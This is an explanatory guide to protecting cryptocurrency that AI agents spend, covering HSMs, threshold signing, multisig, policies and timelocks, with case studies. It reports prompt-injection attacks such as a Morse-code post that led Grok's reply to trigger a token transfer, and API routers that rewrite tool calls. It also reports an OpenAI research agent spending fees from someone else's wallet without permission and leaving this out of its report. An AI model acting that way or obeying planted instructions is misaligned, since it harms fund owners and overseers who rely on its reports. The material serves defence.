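# Protecting funds controlled by AI agents: hardware security modules, threshold signing, multisig and timelocks

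## What an agent needs in order to spend, and what can be controlled

An AI agent that spends funds is a program that uses a language model to decide on payments or trades and asks other software to carry them out. If the funds are cryptocurrency, ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain under common rules, so no operator can correct an entry on request. The computers accept an instruction to move funds only if it has a valid digital signature, and they do not check whether the payment was wise or intended.

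Protecting the funds therefore means controlling the *signing perimeter*, which is all the keys, machines, rules and people between a request to sign and a valid signature. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and resists attempts to extract it. Threshold signing lets several machines produce one signature from separate shares of a key, so that no machine ever holds the whole key. A multisig account requires signatures from several separate keys. A policy is a set of fixed rules about things such as amounts and recipients, and a timelock delays an approved action.

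Companies that hold cryptocurrency used all of these before agents existed, mostly with a person deciding what to pay. An agent changes who is asking. As Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out, a mistaken trading signal need not cost anything until someone acts on it, while a signature from a wallet itself alters who owns and owes what. (A wallet is the software or device that manages keys and produces signatures.)

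### Keys, signatures and accounts

A private key is a secret number. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain that can also run programs, it is 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The wallet uses elliptic-curve arithmetic to compute a public key, *Q* = *d*·*G*, where *d* is the private key and *G* is a publicly known point on the curve. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *d* from *Q*. The account's address, which works like an account number, is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key, according to *Ethereum accounts* in Ethereum's developer documentation.

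The wallet signs a message by combining the private key with the message's exact content. Anyone can check the signature against the public key without learning the private key. If someone alters one digit of the amount after signing, the check fails. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Cryptography* notes that the private key never travels over the network.

A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. It names a recipient and an amount, sets a ceiling on fees, and may carry a field of data. It also has a *nonce*, a counter that goes up by one with each transaction from the account. Only one transaction with a given nonce can execute, which prevents anyone from replaying an old payment. The signature proves that someone used this key to sign this content, but not that the right party used it or had a good reason to. The documentation's companion page, *Transactions*, therefore overstates what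 the signature proves when it says the transaction "was not sent fraudulently".

The recipient can be another key holder's account or a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. Most tokens, including the dollar-backed ones that agents tend to pay with, are smart contracts that keep a table of balances. A contract can also hold funds. It has no private key, and its code controls the funds but runs only in response to a transaction that someone else starts. A *smart account* is a contract that holds funds and enforces rules beyond a single signature check, such as a daily limit.

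Finality is the point after which the network will not reverse a transaction. Ethereum's validators, computers whose owners have deposited funds as a guarantee of honest work, gather transactions into blocks and vote on them. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*, a block normally becomes final in 13 to 19 minutes, and if two conflicting blocks both became final, at least a third of all deposits could be confiscated. The fast confirmation rule itself gives a weaker assurance after about 13 seconds, which holds if messages between honest validators arrive in under 8 seconds and honest participants hold at least 75% of the deposits. Solana, another large network, changed its consensus protocol on 21 October 2026. The developer, Anza, says this cut the time to finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds (The Block, *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting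 finality to 150 milliseconds*, 2026).

None of these intervals gives the sender a right to withdraw a payment that a block already contains. The wait for finality covers the risk that the network discards or reorders a block. Anyone who wants time to reconsider has to build in a delay.

### Why a key is unlike a password

When a customer sends a password, the bank checks it against its own record and then decides whether to pay. The bank can refuse an unusual payment, lock the account, issue a new password and sometimes get the money back. An API token is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service. The service that issued it can likewise restrict it to certain actions and cancel it at any time.

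A private key has no issuer who could cancel it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, contrasts private keys with the credentials used for ordinary web services, which grant limited permissions and where an error usually does little damage. A private key is a bearer asset, like cash, so whoever holds it can spend the funds, and an error can mean permanent loss. The funds never leave the ledger, so a thief only needs to copy the key. The copy works as well as the original, and copying it need not leave a trace.

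The owner of an ordinary account also can't replace a stolen key and keep the same address, because the address derives from the key. The owner has to move everything to a new address before the thief takes it. A smart account can keep its address, because its code can remove one authorised key and add another. The issuer of a dollar-backed token may freeze a stolen balance, or an exchange may hold a thief's deposit, but both depend on speed and on someone else's cooperation.

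### One payment, from decision to settlement

Suppose a company runs an agent that buys weather data and pays suppliers in a dollar-backed token on Ethereum. An invoice for about 990 dollars arrives.

1. The model produces text that amounts to a decision to pay. Nothing binding has happened yet. The operator can filter what the agent reads and instruct it to be careful, but a language model's output varies from run to run, and planted text can steer it. These measures lower the rate of bad requests without giving any guarantee.

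2. The software around the model turns the text into a tool call, a structured request with a function name, a recipient and an amount. Ordinary code can reject malformed or unknown values at this point. The operator also chooses which tools exist. One that pays invoices already on file gives the agent much less room than one that signs whatever it receives.

3. Other code builds the transaction. For a token payment, the "to" field holds the address of the token's contract, and the supplier's address sits inside the data field, so a check that reads only the "to" field would miss the actual recipient. *Transactions* decodes an example. The first four bytes, a9059cbb, select the function, here a transfer, although several known functions share that code. The amount, 3b0559f4, is 990,206,452 in decimal. That is about 990 units of a token with six decimal places, and less than a billionth of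 a unit if the token has eighteen. Approving such bytes without an independent way of seeing what they will do is *blind signing*. Simulation helps: a program runs the transaction against a copy of the ledger and lists the balances that would change.

4. A policy check compares the transaction with the rules: is the supplier on the list, is the amount under the limit, has the day's budget run out? The check has to decode the bytes that the signer will actually sign, since the agent's description of them may be wrong. It can refuse, approve, or pass the request to a person.

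5. The *signer*, meaning the device, service or person that holds the key or part of it, produces the signature. An HSM or a set of threshold signers does its work here. So does a *co-signer*, an automated signer separate from the agent that adds its part only if the request meets the policy.

6. The wallet broadcasts the signed transaction. Monad's *transaction lifecycle*, the documentation of another network, treats this as its own step: the wallet signs first and then submits the result to a node, a computer that accepts transactions and passes them on. Anyone who obtains the signed bytes can submit them, so keeping them back after a change of mind is unreliable. The sender can try to void a pending payment by sending a different transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee, and this works only if the replacement gets into a block first. Pending transactions are often public, and traders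 can profit by placing their own orders around a large trade. A limit on the acceptable price, written into the transaction, caps that loss.

7. A validator includes the transaction in a block and the contract's code runs. If the funds sit in a smart account, its rules apply now: the code counts multisig approvals, enforces a spending limit, or starts a timelock in place of a transfer. When a check fails, the code reverts, which undoes the changes, though the fee is gone. These rules hold even if an attacker controls every machine the company owns, provided that the keys on those machines cannot change the rules.

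Monitoring after execution can catch a bad payment and stop the next one, but it cannot reverse the first. Alqithami divides the same route into six stages, from observing data to verifying the result, and puts policy and human approval in the fourth, before any signature exists. He also observes that failures cross stages, as when a planted instruction enters while the agent is reading and does its damage during planning. A later check can therefore catch an error without identifying its cause, which is a good reason to work on steps 4, 5 and 7 even if the model seems reliable.

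### Four questions about any design

BlockSec's *Key Management & Operational Security for Crypto Payments* (2026) separates three independent choices in custody: how many parties must authorise a signature, what hardware protects the key, and how exposed the key is to the internet. The security firm objects that discussions of custody tend to present HSMs, multisig and other protections as rival products. Any combination of the three choices is possible. For instance, each key of a multisig can be stored in an HSM, while the shares of a threshold scheme are usually stored in isolated regions of server processors.

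BlockSec's scheme leaves out the scope of a signature, and an agent's authority depends mostly on that scope. For an agent, it helps to divide the problem slightly differently, into four questions: where the key resides, who can cause it to sign, what a signature can do, and how soon the signature takes effect.

| Protection | Where the key resides | Who can cause a signature | What a signature can do | How soon it takes effect |
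|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Inside one tamper-resistant device | Anyone with valid access to the device | No change | No change |
| Threshold signing | In shares on several machines | Enough share holders acting together | No change: the result is one ordinary signature | When enough signers have responded |
| Multisig | In several places, one full key per signer | Each signer, for its own key | One alone moves nothing; a quorum can do whatever the account allows | When the quorum has signed |
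| Policy | No change | Only requests within the rules get a signature, if the signer enforces them | Limited amounts, recipients and functions, if the account enforces them | Large requests can go to slower approval |
| Timelock | No change | No change | Starts a waiting period | After the delay, unless someone cancels |

The entries describe each method used alone and set up correctly. A *quorum*, written *m*-of-*n*, is the number of signers an account or scheme requires, and it adds protection against bad requests only if the signers judge each request independently. If all three machines in a 2-of-3 threshold scheme approve whatever the agent sends, a harmful request goes through just as it would with a single key. The scheme still protects the key itself, because a thief who breaks into one machine learns nothing useful about it.

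The third question is the easiest to underrate, because a signature can do more than make one payment. A call to a token contract can let another address withdraw tokens later without another signature from the owner. Since an upgrade known as EIP-7702, the owner of an ordinary Ethereum account can also sign an authorisation that attaches a contract's code to the account. The code stays attached until the owner signs a new authorisation to change or clear it. This can give an old account some of the abilities of a smart account, but if the contract is hostile, that one signature hands over control of the account. The original private key keeps its full authority in either case, so rules in the attached code do not restrict someone who has stolen the key.

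### Stealing a key and misusing it

An attacker who cannot read a key may still be able to get the agent to use it for a bad purpose. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, make this point about agents that sign software changes and documents, and it also applies to payments. When the key is in hardware, no program on the host can read it, but the hardware will sign any request that arrives through a valid session. It cannot distinguish a request the operator wants from one caused by an instruction hidden in something the agent read. Computer scientists call an agent misused in this way a *confused deputy*, a component that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority.

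Two kinds of failure lead to such a request. A *compromised agent* is one whose host, credentials or software an attacker controls. Say the weather-data company installs a software update with a back door. The attacker logs in to the agent's server, finds the credentials for the signing service, and sends it a request to pay 990 dollars to his own address, all without involving the language model.

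A *misdirected agent* runs as built but requests a harmful transaction because of error, planted instructions or its own bad judgement. Suppose the same company's agent opens a supplier's web page to which someone has added a line about new payment details, without breaking into any system. The agent accepts the new details and requests a payment of 990 dollars to the address given there.

The request that reaches the signer can be byte-for-byte identical in both cases. A list of approved recipients stops both, without the signer having to distinguish between them. The list would not help if the agent misread the invoice and paid the genuine supplier ten times over. Preventing that requires a limit on the amount.

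When an agent is misdirected, the code on its own server still runs, so the validation in step 2 still applies. An attacker on that server can skip the validation, and can also learn the limits and split a theft into payments that fit under them. Checks meant for a compromised agent therefore have to run somewhere the agent's credentials don't give access to.

Keeping the key secret can still limit how long the damage lasts. A thief with a copy of the key can sign from anywhere until the funds are gone or the owner has moved them. An attacker who can only send requests to an HSM can no longer obtain signatures once the operator cuts off the session. However, any withdrawal permissions he has already obtained stay in force on the ledger until the owner revokes them, and a transaction signed in advance with a later nonce remains usable until the account uses that nonce for another transaction.

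## Listing the ways an agent can lose the funds

A compromised agent and a misdirected agent can send the signer the same request by different routes, and a check that blocks one route may not block another. The documented cases cover most of these routes, but they are few and several come from experiments involving little money, so they show what can go wrong better than how often it does. The ledger shows that funds moved, but the explanation usually comes from a developer's account, a researcher's reconstruction or a social media post, which are not equally reliable.

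### Keys the agent could read

The creators of Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, launched an autonomous agent called Owockibot to build apps and collect user feedback. It had internet access, a treasury to spend on this work, and the key to a *hot wallet*, a wallet whose key is stored on an internet-connected machine. *Can AI agents protect private keys?*, an article from the news site Cryptopolitan, reports that in February 2026 the agent published its keys in several places while denying that it had done so. The loss was about $2,100, because the team had given the agent little money. The team disconnected it and said it would have no internet access in future.

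The keys leaked in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but nobody has established how they got there. Some of the information the agent could access was in plain text. Part of the project's community suspected a new kind of "rug pull", in which a project's insiders steal the money.

Whichever account is right, the remedy is to keep the key from the agent, since it can't publish a key it never had. Other developers have given agents cryptocurrency and let users pay a fee to try to persuade them to reveal the key. Cryptopolitan concludes that a model given a secret will reveal it in some form after enough time and prompts. That may be too strong, but an instruction to keep a secret is only one of many pieces of text that affect the model's output, so no operator can show in advance that the model will follow it.

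### A host under someone else's control

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. It has permission to execute system commands and, in some installations, is connected to a wallet. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reported on 10 February that researchers had found control panels open to outsiders, keys stored in plain text, and ways for planted text to make the agent run commands on the host computer. These findings show that installations were exposed, but they do not by themselves show that anyone emptied a wallet this way.

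An intruder who reaches such a panel can copy a plaintext key. The same issue of the newsletter attributes a $27.3 million loss at Step Finance, a cryptocurrency platform, to compromised devices belonging to executives. No agent was involved in that theft, but a server that holds an agent's signing credentials is a similar target to an executive's laptop, and it is online all day.

A thief who compromises the host can take the agent's memory as well as its credentials. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* of 23 February 2026 describes *infostealers*, malware that collects stored secrets, doing this. If the agent pays suppliers, its memory may show whom it pays, when, and how large a payment can be without triggering a review. A thief could use these details to make fraudulent requests look ordinary.

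### A public reply that became a payment order

The largest loss from an agent's wallet with a reasonably clear cause involved two agents and no stolen key. Grok, a language model run by xAI, answers posts publicly on the social network X. Bankrbot, a bot run by the service Bankr, carries out transfers that users request in their posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* cites Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, as saying that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI do not.

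That rule works for a person, who normally writes his own posts, but Grok's account posts text that strangers ask for. In May 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message ordering a transfer of tokens. Grok decoded the message and repeated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* describes this sequence and puts the value at about $200,000. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

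According to the developer, 80% of the funds were returned, and DRB holders were to discuss whether the attacker could keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The remainder is worth $30,000 to $40,000 on the estimates above. The recovery is little evidence of how well the wallet was protected, since the funds had already left it.

Grok's wallet also held a Bankr Club Membership NFT (a unique token on the blockchain), which appears to have expanded the wallet's permission to make transfers within Bankr. In CryptoSlate's account, the attacker noticed the token there beforehand. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, he reportedly sent it to the wallet himself. If so, an outsider would have expanded the agent's authority by sending it a token. CryptoSlate treats the token as one part of Bankr's permission system and not as the full explanation, so its exact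 role remains uncertain, but the path from Grok's reply to the transfer is fairly well supported.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok to prevent planted instructions from passing from one language model to another, but the developers did not carry this block over to the latest version. They restored it after the theft and advised operators to restrict which IP addresses can send commands, use API keys with limited permissions, and switch off commands from replies on X.

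A list of approved recipients would have stopped this transfer, but better protection of the key would not have. If the signer or the account enforces the list, it also stays in place when the bot is rewritten. The block on Grok's replies was evidently lost in a rewrite.

Later that month attackers breached 14 Bankr wallets. The suspected cause comes from an outside analyst, so the incident is weak evidence for any particular defence.

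### Intermediaries that can rewrite a tool call

Most agents send their conversation over the internet to a company that runs the language model, and receive text or a tool call in return. Many operators place an *API router* in between, a service that accepts requests in one format and relays them to one of several model providers. It can save money, and it keeps the agent working when one provider fails. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider, so the router can read everything in the conversation, including any private key, and can alter the tool call on its way back. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

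To test whether routers abuse this position, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes their procedure in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also planted secrets in the traffic: Amazon cloud credentials whose use they could detect, and an Ethereum private key that controlled some funds.

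Nine of the 428 routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote a tool call so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software. Someone used the cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in traffic through seventeen of the free routers. One free router drained the ether controlled by a planted private key, and the researchers lost less than $50. The attribution is unusually strong for this kind of theft because the researchers owned the key and knew where they had sent it.

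Chaofan Shou, one of the paper's authors, reported a much larger loss in a post on X, saying that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reproduces the post. The claim is separate from the experiment and has no published evidence comparable to the paper's, so it should not be counted among confirmed losses.

The proportions describe a cheap, loosely supervised part of the market. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded enterprise services. One bad router among 28 paid ones is too few to show whether paid routers are better or worse than free ones. The count of nine may be low, because other routers could have hidden their behaviour better than the two that were caught hiding it. An operator who tested either of those two with ten harmless requests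 would have seen nothing wrong. One started altering tool calls only after 50 requests. The other did so only in Rust or Go projects, and only in sessions that appeared to run every tool call without asking anyone.

The router leaves the tool's name and the request's format intact and changes one value, such as the web address of an installer or a couple of letters in the name of a software package. With a payment tool, the value could be the recipient's address. That is a small extrapolation from the study, in which the nine routers altered commands and software packages.

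A changed payment address only misdirects the agent. If the agent executes a changed system command, however, the attacker may gain control of the server, which would compromise the agent from then on. In either case, the agent's log would show the altered tool call as the model's response, so an investigator could easily mistake the attack for bad judgement by the model.

Liu and colleagues next built their own router and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether the response was genuine. Calls with altered commands arrived in valid form every time, and calls with altered package names did so 99.6% of the time. Crosley relays the researchers' caution that these figures measure only arrival, since a request for approval or a sandbox could still prevent execution.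 *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines whether tampering changes what coding agents actually execute on realistic tasks.

Liu and colleagues provide partial evidence of how often agents ask a person before running tool calls. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and operators of other routers began to pass customers' traffic through them. The decoys recorded 440 Codex sessions containing 99 different credentials, and 401 of the sessions (91%) ran tool calls without asking a person for approval. The customers had no way of noticing that their traffic passed through the decoys. A client chooses only the first router, which may pass the traffic to a second and a third. Running one's own router avoids relying on a stranger's, but that router can still read and rewrite everything. Crosley reports a flaw in LiteLLM, a router that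 companies host themselves, that let any logged-in user send the router's model-provider credentials to a destination of that user's choice.

The researchers also tested defences on synthetic examples. A filter that allowed only downloads from listed domains and installations of listed packages blocked every altered command, and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. When the attacker knew about the filter and put his file on a permitted domain, the filter blocked none of the altered commands. Screening for unusual calls flagged 89.0% of simple alterations but only about half of disguised ones, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls.

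A list of approved payment recipients can fail in the same way as a list of permitted domains. An attacker can do little if the list contains only known suppliers. But if it includes a public exchange contract, anyone can arrange to take the other side of a bad trade there, and the agent's transaction still goes to an approved address.

If the model provider signed every tool call, the agent could detect alterations, but according to Crosley, the researchers knew of no major provider that offered this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in an *enclave*, an isolated region of a processor, and giving clients evidence they can check of which code is running there. The router reads each request before the provider does, so a provider's signature would not protect a secret the agent sends, and private keys have to stay out of the conversation altogether.

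### Errors with no attacker

An agent can also misread an invoice, pay it twice or get an amount wrong. A loss reported in the *Blockchain Security Brief* of 23 February 2026 did not involve an agent's wallet, but it shows that a simple mistake can pass several reviews. Someone left one multiplication out of financial code, and an AI review, human reviewers and the project's governance process all approved the code. Bots carried out liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral) as soon as the error made them possible, and $1.78 million was lost. Rekt News gives the missing multiplication as the cause, without qualification.

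Three approvers gave no protection because they all missed the same omission. A quorum of signers who all rely on the agent's own summary of a payment could likewise miss the same error. A useful second check uses other information, such as the original invoice or the price on a different exchange.

A tenfold error in a payment can be more dangerous than a much larger one. If an agent uses eighteen decimal places for a token that has six, it tries to send a trillion times the intended amount, and the transfer fails for lack of funds. A tenfold overpayment to the right supplier is a well-formed payment and goes through unless a limit on the amount stops it. The agent may also repeat the error on every invoice with the same layout, so a daily limit matters as well as a limit on each payment.

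### Spending without permission

The next case, which involved neither a planted instruction nor a simple mistake, occurred on 26 June 2026 during the internal training of an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. The model's task was to update a prototype cryptocurrency trading app and install the app's contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have no market value. Installing a contract requires a network fee even there. According to the incident report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had supplied no funded wallet and had not permitted the model to spend from an account it found for itself.

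The model first tried and failed to get test tokens from services that give them away. It then signed a transaction with the private key of somebody else's wallet and paid the fees from that account. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model moved no tokens to another wallet, so only the fees were lost. In its recorded reasoning, the model had questioned whether using the wallet was ethical and concluded that the funds were abandoned and worthless.

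The agent's final report left out the spending. Engadget writes that the agent hid it, but quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "did not disclose" it. The omission is certain, but whether the agent meant to conceal the spending is harder to establish. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs, and disclosed it in October. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) quotes the company's diagnosis that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and treat that judgment as a replacement for the owner's consent.

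This case has the best evidence here about the agent's side of events, because OpenAI had both the record of actions and the reasoning. But it is a single case, and The Paypers notes that OpenAI did not intend such disclosures to show how often this behaviour occurs. The tokens' lack of value was also part of the model's justification, so it is unknown whether the model would have acted the same way with real money.

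The agent had no wallet and used someone else's, so limits on its own wallet would not have helped. The owner of the other account could have prevented the spending by keeping the key secret or requiring a second signature. The agent's operator has to control which networks and credentials the agent can reach. OpenAI took this approach, adding safeguards against live internet access in similar tests and extending its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gets online. An operator also needs transaction records from the ledger and the signer, because the agent's own report may be incomplete.

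### Rules within the agent's reach

None of the cases above shows an agent raising its own spending limit, but two come close. If the attacker did send the membership token to Grok's wallet, he changed what the wallet was allowed to do before making any request. And in July 2026, as Grigera Naón recounts, OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly with login credentials that others had left exposed. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a capable agent not to change a settings file.

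An agent can change its own policy if it has access to the settings or keys that control it. The limits may be in a file on the agent's server, or its login to the signing service may include administrator rights. If the agent's key is also the owner key of a smart account, it can sign a transaction that removes the account's limits. A planted instruction could tell the agent to add a new recipient to the list of approved recipients and then pay that recipient, and the payment would pass the signer's checks. Policy changes therefore need approval from keys and people that the agent does not control, and a delay gives someone time to notice.

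### Which protection answers which failure

The table treats each failure separately, but an attack can combine several. "Limits" means caps on amounts and daily totals that the signer or the account enforces, outside the agent's control.

| Failure | What can stop it | What can limit the loss | What does little by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key leaked | An HSM or threshold signing, so that the agent never has the whole key; multisig, if the other keys are elsewhere | A small balance in the agent's wallet | Instructing the agent to keep the key secret |
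| Host taken over | Co-signers or multisig signers on separate systems that check each request | Limits; a timelock on large transfers | An HSM that signs for any valid session |
| Planted instruction | A list of approved recipients; a person's approval for new ones | Limits; a timelock, if someone reviews the queue | Threshold signers that approve whatever the agent sends |
| Altered tool call | A direct connection to the model provider; a recipient list that the signer enforces | Limits; a sandbox for system commands | Encryption between agent and router; a short trial of the router |
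| Model error | A check against the original invoice or an independent price | Limits on each payment and on the day's total | A recipient list, when the recipient is correct |
| Unauthorised initiative | Restricted network access; no usable credentials within the agent's reach | Alerts from network and ledger monitoring | Limits on the agent's own wallet, if it uses another |
| Policy changed by the agent | Separate administrator keys, with a quorum of people for changes | A timelock on policy changes, with an alert to someone who can cancel | Limits stored on the agent's server |

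## Keeping the key inside hardware

An operator can keep the key away from an agent such as Owockibot by storing the key in a separate device and letting the agent's server only request signatures. A thief with access to the server can still make requests, or target whoever grants permission to make them. Attackers did so in 2026 at Resolv, the issuer of a dollar-pegged token, and at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

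### How an HSM handles a key

The HSM creates the private key itself, using random bits from a physical noise source. The host receives only the public key and a handle, which is a label for referring to the private key later. The operator sets the key's attributes. In PKCS #11, a programming interface that most HSMs support, one attribute allows a key to sign and another makes it permanently non-extractable.

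Creating a key inside a device protects it only if the key is random enough to be unpredictable. In August 2026 thieves took more than $100 million in Bitcoin from thousands of wallets secured by devices from Coinkite, a Canadian maker of hardware wallets for individual owners. *Binance hack exposes unsolvable crypto risk* (Ghosh and Patterson) attributes the theft to a software flaw that made the private keys predictable. Tamper protection can't prevent such a theft, because anyone who can predict a key can compute it on another machine.

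To get a signature, the agent's software logs in to the HSM with a PIN or a certificate and sends the key's handle, the name of a signing algorithm and the bytes to sign. The HSM checks that this user may sign with this key, computes the signature and returns it. Administrators have separate logins for creating users and changing settings, and many HSMs require several administrators to present smart cards together.

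HSMs can fail, so the operator needs a backup of the private key. The device encrypts the private key under another key, the *wrapping key*, and outputs the result. Only an HSM with the same wrapping key can restore it. This function has a long history of misuse. In 2003 Jolyon Clulow described how a user of a PKCS #11 device could have it wrap a secret key and then decrypt the result as an ordinary message. If the device allowed the same key to be used for both wrapping and decrypting, it output the secret key unencrypted. Making the agent's key non-extractable prevents this attack. The operator then backs up the key with the manufacturer's separate backup function, which only administrators should be able to use.

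An HSM erases its keys when its sensors detect an opened case, drilling, or abnormal temperature or voltage. These sensors offer little protection against someone who replaces or alters a device before the customer receives it. In October 2026, according to Ghosh and Patterson, criminals tampered with Ledger hardware wallets distributed by a reseller in Southeast Asia. Blockchain researchers estimated the losses at more than $90 million, and Ledger said nobody had breached its own systems.

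An HSM also records logins, administrative changes and, if the operator turns this on, individual signatures. Comparing this log with the payment software's is useful because a signature without a matching payment request suggests that somebody else is using the agent's login.

### What FIPS 140-3 validation covers

Manufacturers usually advertise an HSM by its level under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the device, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues the certificate. The tests cover the algorithms, random number generator, logins, key handling and self-tests. Physical requirements rise with the level. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, Level 3 requires the device to respond to tampering, for example by erasing the keys when someone opens a cover, and Level 4 requires it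 to detect an intrusion from any direction.

The previous version, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, one change since then is that laboratories can now test devices at the higher security levels for non-invasive attacks, in which someone measures a device's power use or radio emissions to learn about the key without opening the case.

Many devices on sale in late 2026 will still have the older certificate, FIPS 140-2. NIST, the American standards institute that helps run the programme, scheduled these certificates to move to a Historical list after 21 September 2026. Federal agencies may keep those modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* explains that existing installations remain usable. The change doesn't mean that anyone found a flaw in them. For a new purchase, it makes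 sense to ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate and check that it names the exact hardware and firmware on offer.

An HSM's validation certificate does not cover the scripts and people around the device. On 30 April 2025, eMudhra, an Indian company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites, held a ceremony to create keys in HSMs validated to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. Business Today's *What caused the eMudhra security key crisis?* reports that the staff used their own Python script to transfer keys between two HSMs. A bug in the script left eight keys, which should have been about 115 digits long, with lengths of 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237 digits. The script also left copies of the keys in the memory of an ordinary computer.

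All eight numbers fit in a single byte. Since a public key is *Q* = *d*·*G*, an attacker only had to compute the first 255 multiples of *G* and look for a match. Yet Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why* reports that the certificates had gone through independent audits two years in a row. An outside researcher found the problem, possibly with help from AI. eMudhra revoked 16 certificates and left the business.

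According to the same article, the company said that the original strong keys still existed and that the transfer had produced a second, weak set, which it then published. Comparing the published public keys with the original ones would have revealed the substitution. Before sending any money to a new address, an agent's operator can make the same comparison by deriving an address from the public key that the HSM reported when it created the key, then checking that the two addresses match.

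### Why a hash is not enough to judge a payment

An Ethereum wallet signs a *hash* of the transaction, a 32-byte fingerprint of its entire content. HSMs and cloud key services generally accept a hash from the caller. For Ethereum, the caller often has to supply it because many of these products do not offer Keccak-256, the hash function Ethereum uses.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover the content from a hash, and changing one digit of the content produces an unrelated hash. The weather-data company's 990-dollar payment and a transaction that empties its account both reach the device as 32 random-looking bytes. The device can restrict who may request a signature, and perhaps how many signatures it makes in an hour, but a thief may need only one. It can't enforce a dollar limit or a list of recipients.

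The signer has to receive the complete unsigned transaction, decode it, apply the policy and compute the hash itself. Sending a description along with the hash does not help, because a compromised agent can describe a different payment. The signer must also refuse bare hashes, because an attacker would otherwise submit one to avoid the policy check. Messages that, once signed, let someone withdraw tokens later must be handled the same way, even though they are not transactions.

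### Three products with different trust

"Hardware-protected key" can mean a key held in any of three products. A dedicated HSM is a device that the operator buys, or rents for its exclusive use. A cloud key service gives customers access to a cloud provider's HSMs through ordinary web requests. An enclave lets the operator run its own signing program together with the policy.

| Product | Where the key is during signing | What the product can check | Whom the operator has to trust |
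|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated HSM | Inside the device | The login and the key's attributes; the payment too, on models that run the customer's own code | The maker and the device's administrators |
| Cloud key service | Inside the provider's HSMs | The caller's identity and permissions | The provider and everyone who can change those permissions |
| Enclave | In the enclave's encrypted memory | Anything the operator's program can decode and verify | The processor's maker or the cloud provider, the program's authors, and whoever can physically reach the server |

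Cloud key services are convenient for agents, which often run in the same cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers the Key Management Service (KMS). Each KMS key has exactly one *key policy*, a document that determines who may use the key and how. By default, nobody has any permissions on the key, including the person who created it.

The key policy is a list of permissions, separate from the payment policy that an agent's requests have to meet. According to AWS's *Change a key policy*, a customer can replace the key policy through the management console or with a request called PutKeyPolicy. A person or program with permission to send that request can add itself to the list of those who may sign, so permission to edit the policy is as useful to a thief as permission to sign.

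### The Resolv theft of 22 March 2026

Resolv issued USR, a token meant to be worth one dollar. A customer deposited USDC, another dollar token, in one of Resolv's contracts and requested USR. A program on Resolv's servers then set the amount of USR to create and called the contract's completeSwap() function with that amount. The contract accepted this call only from an account with the SERVICE_ROLE permission.

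*Explained*, by the security firm Halborn, points out that the contract did not check the number of new tokens against the deposit. The contract also set no maximum on new tokens, according to Rekt's anonymously written *Resolv Labs*. One key had held SERVICE_ROLE since May 2024 and also controlled two other contracts. *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, by the security firm CertiK, says the attacker got access to that key through AWS's key management service.

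The attackers first compromised another company's project, which a Resolv contractor had worked on, and obtained a login for his GitHub account. Index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* (2026) describes the rest, quoting Resolv's post-mortem. The login gave the attackers access to Resolv's code repositories, where they added an automated workflow that extracted credentials for Resolv's cloud systems without setting off alarms about outgoing traffic. They then removed their own access to the repository to leave fewer traces.

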